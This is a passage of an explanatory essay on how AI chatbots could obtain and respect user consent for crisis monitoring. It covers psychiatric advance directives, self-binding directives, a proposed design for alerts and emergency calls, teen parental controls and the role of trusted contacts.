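The difference was statistically significant for compulsory admissions but not for admissions overall. Everyone admitted in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 people admitted in the other group had only voluntary ones. The help may therefore have made people more willing to accept hospital care without doing much to keep them out of hospital.

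The directive's own contribution is less clear. Only 29 people in the group that was offered help used their directive in a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. Since 26 fewer people in this group had a compulsory admission, the directives could explain the whole difference only if nearly every use prevented one. Talking through past crises with a peer worker probably helped too.

Other evidence is mixed. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which directives and similar plans reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, note that CRIMSON, a large British trial, did not repeat an earlier reduction in compulsory treatment. They also cite a study in which staff consulted directives in only about 20% of crises. Care matched the instructions in 67% of those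 cases, so staff both read and followed a directive in about 13% of crises.

Nomura and Kanou argue that researchers in the disappointing trials never checked whether staff could find the plans and act on them. This is plausible, though it could excuse almost any failed trial. But they propose testing it by recording how often staff consult a plan and why they override it.

Chatbots have an advantage here because the instructions can be in the same app as the crisis conversation. Someone with bipolar disorder could write: "If I say I've hardly slept for two nights and I'm talking about a mission, show me this note and offer to message my sister." The chatbot would then look for the warning signs the user chose, and could quote the user's own words instead of suggesting a diagnosis.

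The French result also suggests that many users may leave optional settings unused. Everyone in the control group had recently been in hospital against their will, so they had an obvious reason to plan ahead, yet only 7.1% did so after receiving information alone. A chatbot could guide users through the form, but nobody has shown that this would work as well as help from a peer worker.

Enrolment could also make alerts more accurate. If 2% of enrolled users were at risk (a hypothetical figure), about 76% of the flags from a detector like Sona's would be right, compared with 19% among ChatGPT users in general. The gain would be smaller if enrolled users also talked more about past crises, which are easy to mistake for current ones.

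### When the present self objects

Suppose a person enrols in monitoring in March, then in June tells the chatbot to leave their sister out of it. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, is meant for this situation. In such a directive, a patient agrees in advance to compulsory treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient can't revoke the agreement in the circumstances they wrote it for.

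Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed explanations from 565 people who had answered a British survey. The directives were supported by 82%, most of whom said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected them, some because they thought their views when unwell were still valid, and others because they worried about human rights or how the directives would work in practice. The true level of support may be lower, because the survey went to a charity's mailing list and fewer than 6% of the people on it completed it, and because the question began by saying that some people thought the directives were a good idea.

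The main ethical objection is that a directive may override someone who is still competent. Directives are most useful early in an episode, before serious harm, when the person may still be able to make decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts usually override people who are most likely still legally competent. A competent person's latest decision normally takes priority over earlier ones, and people can have good reasons to change their minds. Supporters reply that someone who has been through several episodes may recognise the pattern better while well than at the start of the next one.

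The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have one. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven people with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees generally thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as one would expect from people who had chosen to use directives. Most of their complaints were practical: ordinary excitement was hard to tell from early mania, some directives were out of date, staff on one ward learned about a patient's directive a week after admission, and a crisis could develop before a court gave its approval.

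In one case, a woman's sister warned that the woman was becoming ill, but staff had seen her the day before and thought she was fine. Within weeks, the sister proved right. A chatbot would have even less evidence than the staff, since it can't establish from text whether someone is competent.

For that reason, an advance instruction to a chatbot should permit much less than a Dutch directive. A company could offer two versions. In the ordinary version, the chatbot warns the user before alerting a contact the user has chosen, and doesn't send the alert if the user objects. In the binding version, the chatbot sends the alert even if the user objects, and cancelling the arrangement takes 48 hours. A mistaken alert would mean an awkward message to that contact, which is far less serious than a mistaken hospital admission.

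The binding version is dangerous if the contact is a partner who has become abusive. The user must be able to remove that person at once, but the same ability would let someone in a crisis leave the arrangement. Naming two contacts would mostly solve this problem, because the user could remove one immediately while the other stayed in place for the 48 hours. OpenAI currently allows only one contact, whom the user can remove at any time.

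### One possible design

The following design is illustrative. It assumes an adult user and a page at sign-up that presents each choice separately.

| Response | Default | Notice | How to refuse | What the user can see and correct | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | On | At sign-up, and in the chat if the model changes | Turn off the use of earlier chats | The chatbot's reason for concern, which the user can correct in the chat | Report the reply as unhelpful |
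| Helpline banner | On | The banner, with the reason it appeared | Dismiss it or hide it for a month | The reason | Mark it as irrelevant |
| Stored note | Off | At sign-up, and whenever the system writes a note | Leave it off or delete any note | The full text and expiry date, with a way to edit | Ask staff to check that a deleted note is gone |
| Human review | Off for risk to the user, unless they chose alerts; on for threats to others | At sign-up and before a review; after it for threats, if safe | Turn off alerts; no refusal for threats | What staff read and what they decided | Ask for a different reviewer |
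| Alert to a contact | None until the user answers yes or no | A warning before the alert and a copy of it | Answer no, or cancel under the version chosen | The contacts, warning signs and wording | Ask for a correction to be sent to the contact |
| Emergency call | Only for immediate danger to life when nothing else is likely to work | At sign-up, and during or after the call | No refusal for threats to others; otherwise ask for a crisis team instead of police | Who learned what, and why | Independent review |

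Research gives some support to three of these choices. The focus groups and the bipolar survey support letting people decide while they are well. The French trial supports helping them decide, and the Sona interviews weakly support putting the notice on its own page. Requiring a yes or no answer about alerts follows Wilcox's advice to offer alerts to everyone. But no trial has measured how many people would say yes or whether the question would put them off using the chatbot.

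The rest are judgements. Stored notes are off by default because a mistake in one can affect later conversations, but leaving them off gives up some of the safety gain OpenAI reported for its summaries. Someone who values crisis detection more than privacy could reasonably turn notes on by default and let users delete them. The 48-hour delay is a guess. The exception for threats to others applies whether or not the user consents, because someone else is at risk.

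The emergency call is the hardest choice to defend. The design allows a call for a suicidal user who never agreed to one, on the grounds that most people would want to survive a passing crisis. But a police visit can itself be dangerous. If evidence showed that these visits did more harm than good, the company should drop the exception for risk to the user.

### Teenagers and their parents

A parent can agree to monitoring on a young child's behalf, but a 16-year-old has their own views and can easily open another account. With OpenAI's parental alerts, either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent finds out if the teenager does so, according to CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety*. This lets teenagers refuse monitoring, but not secretly, which is a reasonable compromise if the parent is supportive.

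Fear of a parent finding out already keeps some teenagers silent about suicidal thoughts. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* reports that low parental support can make them less likely to disclose a suicide attempt. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. Letting teenagers name another adult to be contacted, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, might help some of them. The company would still need a rule for when to tell the parents as well, and research on chatbots has not yet established what that rule should be.

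Families also need to know how much protection they have agreed to. In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's teen accounts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

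Not all of the 450 prompts called for an alert, so the two alerts don't give a detection rate. Waiting for a pattern can be a sensible way to avoid false alarms. But a parent who linked accounts yesterday would probably expect an alert if their child wrote plainly about suicide today, and the company should tell parents if alerts don't work that way. The testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13. A teenager who registers as an adult could therefore miss both the protections and the request for consent.

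Consent can also go out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Families who linked accounts in 2025 had agreed to a narrower set of alerts. A company that widens its alerts should ask both the parent and the teenager for consent again.

### Contacts and people who refuse

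The contact takes on a burden too, so their consent matters. With Trusted Contact, they can decline the role or leave it at any time, and OpenAI tells them they aren't solely responsible for the user's safety. This is a good arrangement, though a contact who gets a message at 3 a.m. may still feel responsible. Asking contacts when they can usually respond would help, as would having a second contact.

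However, OpenAI receives the contact's name and email address, and possibly a phone number, before the contact has agreed to anything. OpenAI says it uses these details only to run the feature and keep it secure, but it may retain some of them longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. If the user sent the invitation as a link instead, OpenAI would learn who the contact was only if the contact accepted.

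Some people will refuse alerts, notes and review of their crises. The chatbot should still respond well to what they write in the current conversation, since that requires no record and no other person. A company may be unable to let them refuse crisis detection altogether, because some state laws require it, but the company can limit the response to a careful reply and a helpline number.

Respecting refusals means accepting that some people who refuse will come to harm that an alert might have prevented. The person with the mission may well be one of them. But overriding every refusal would make the choice meaningless and could drive people to services with no safeguards. The company could repeat the offer once a year, or a few weeks after a crisis seems to have passed, when the person may be able to think about it clearly and has a recent reason to say yes.
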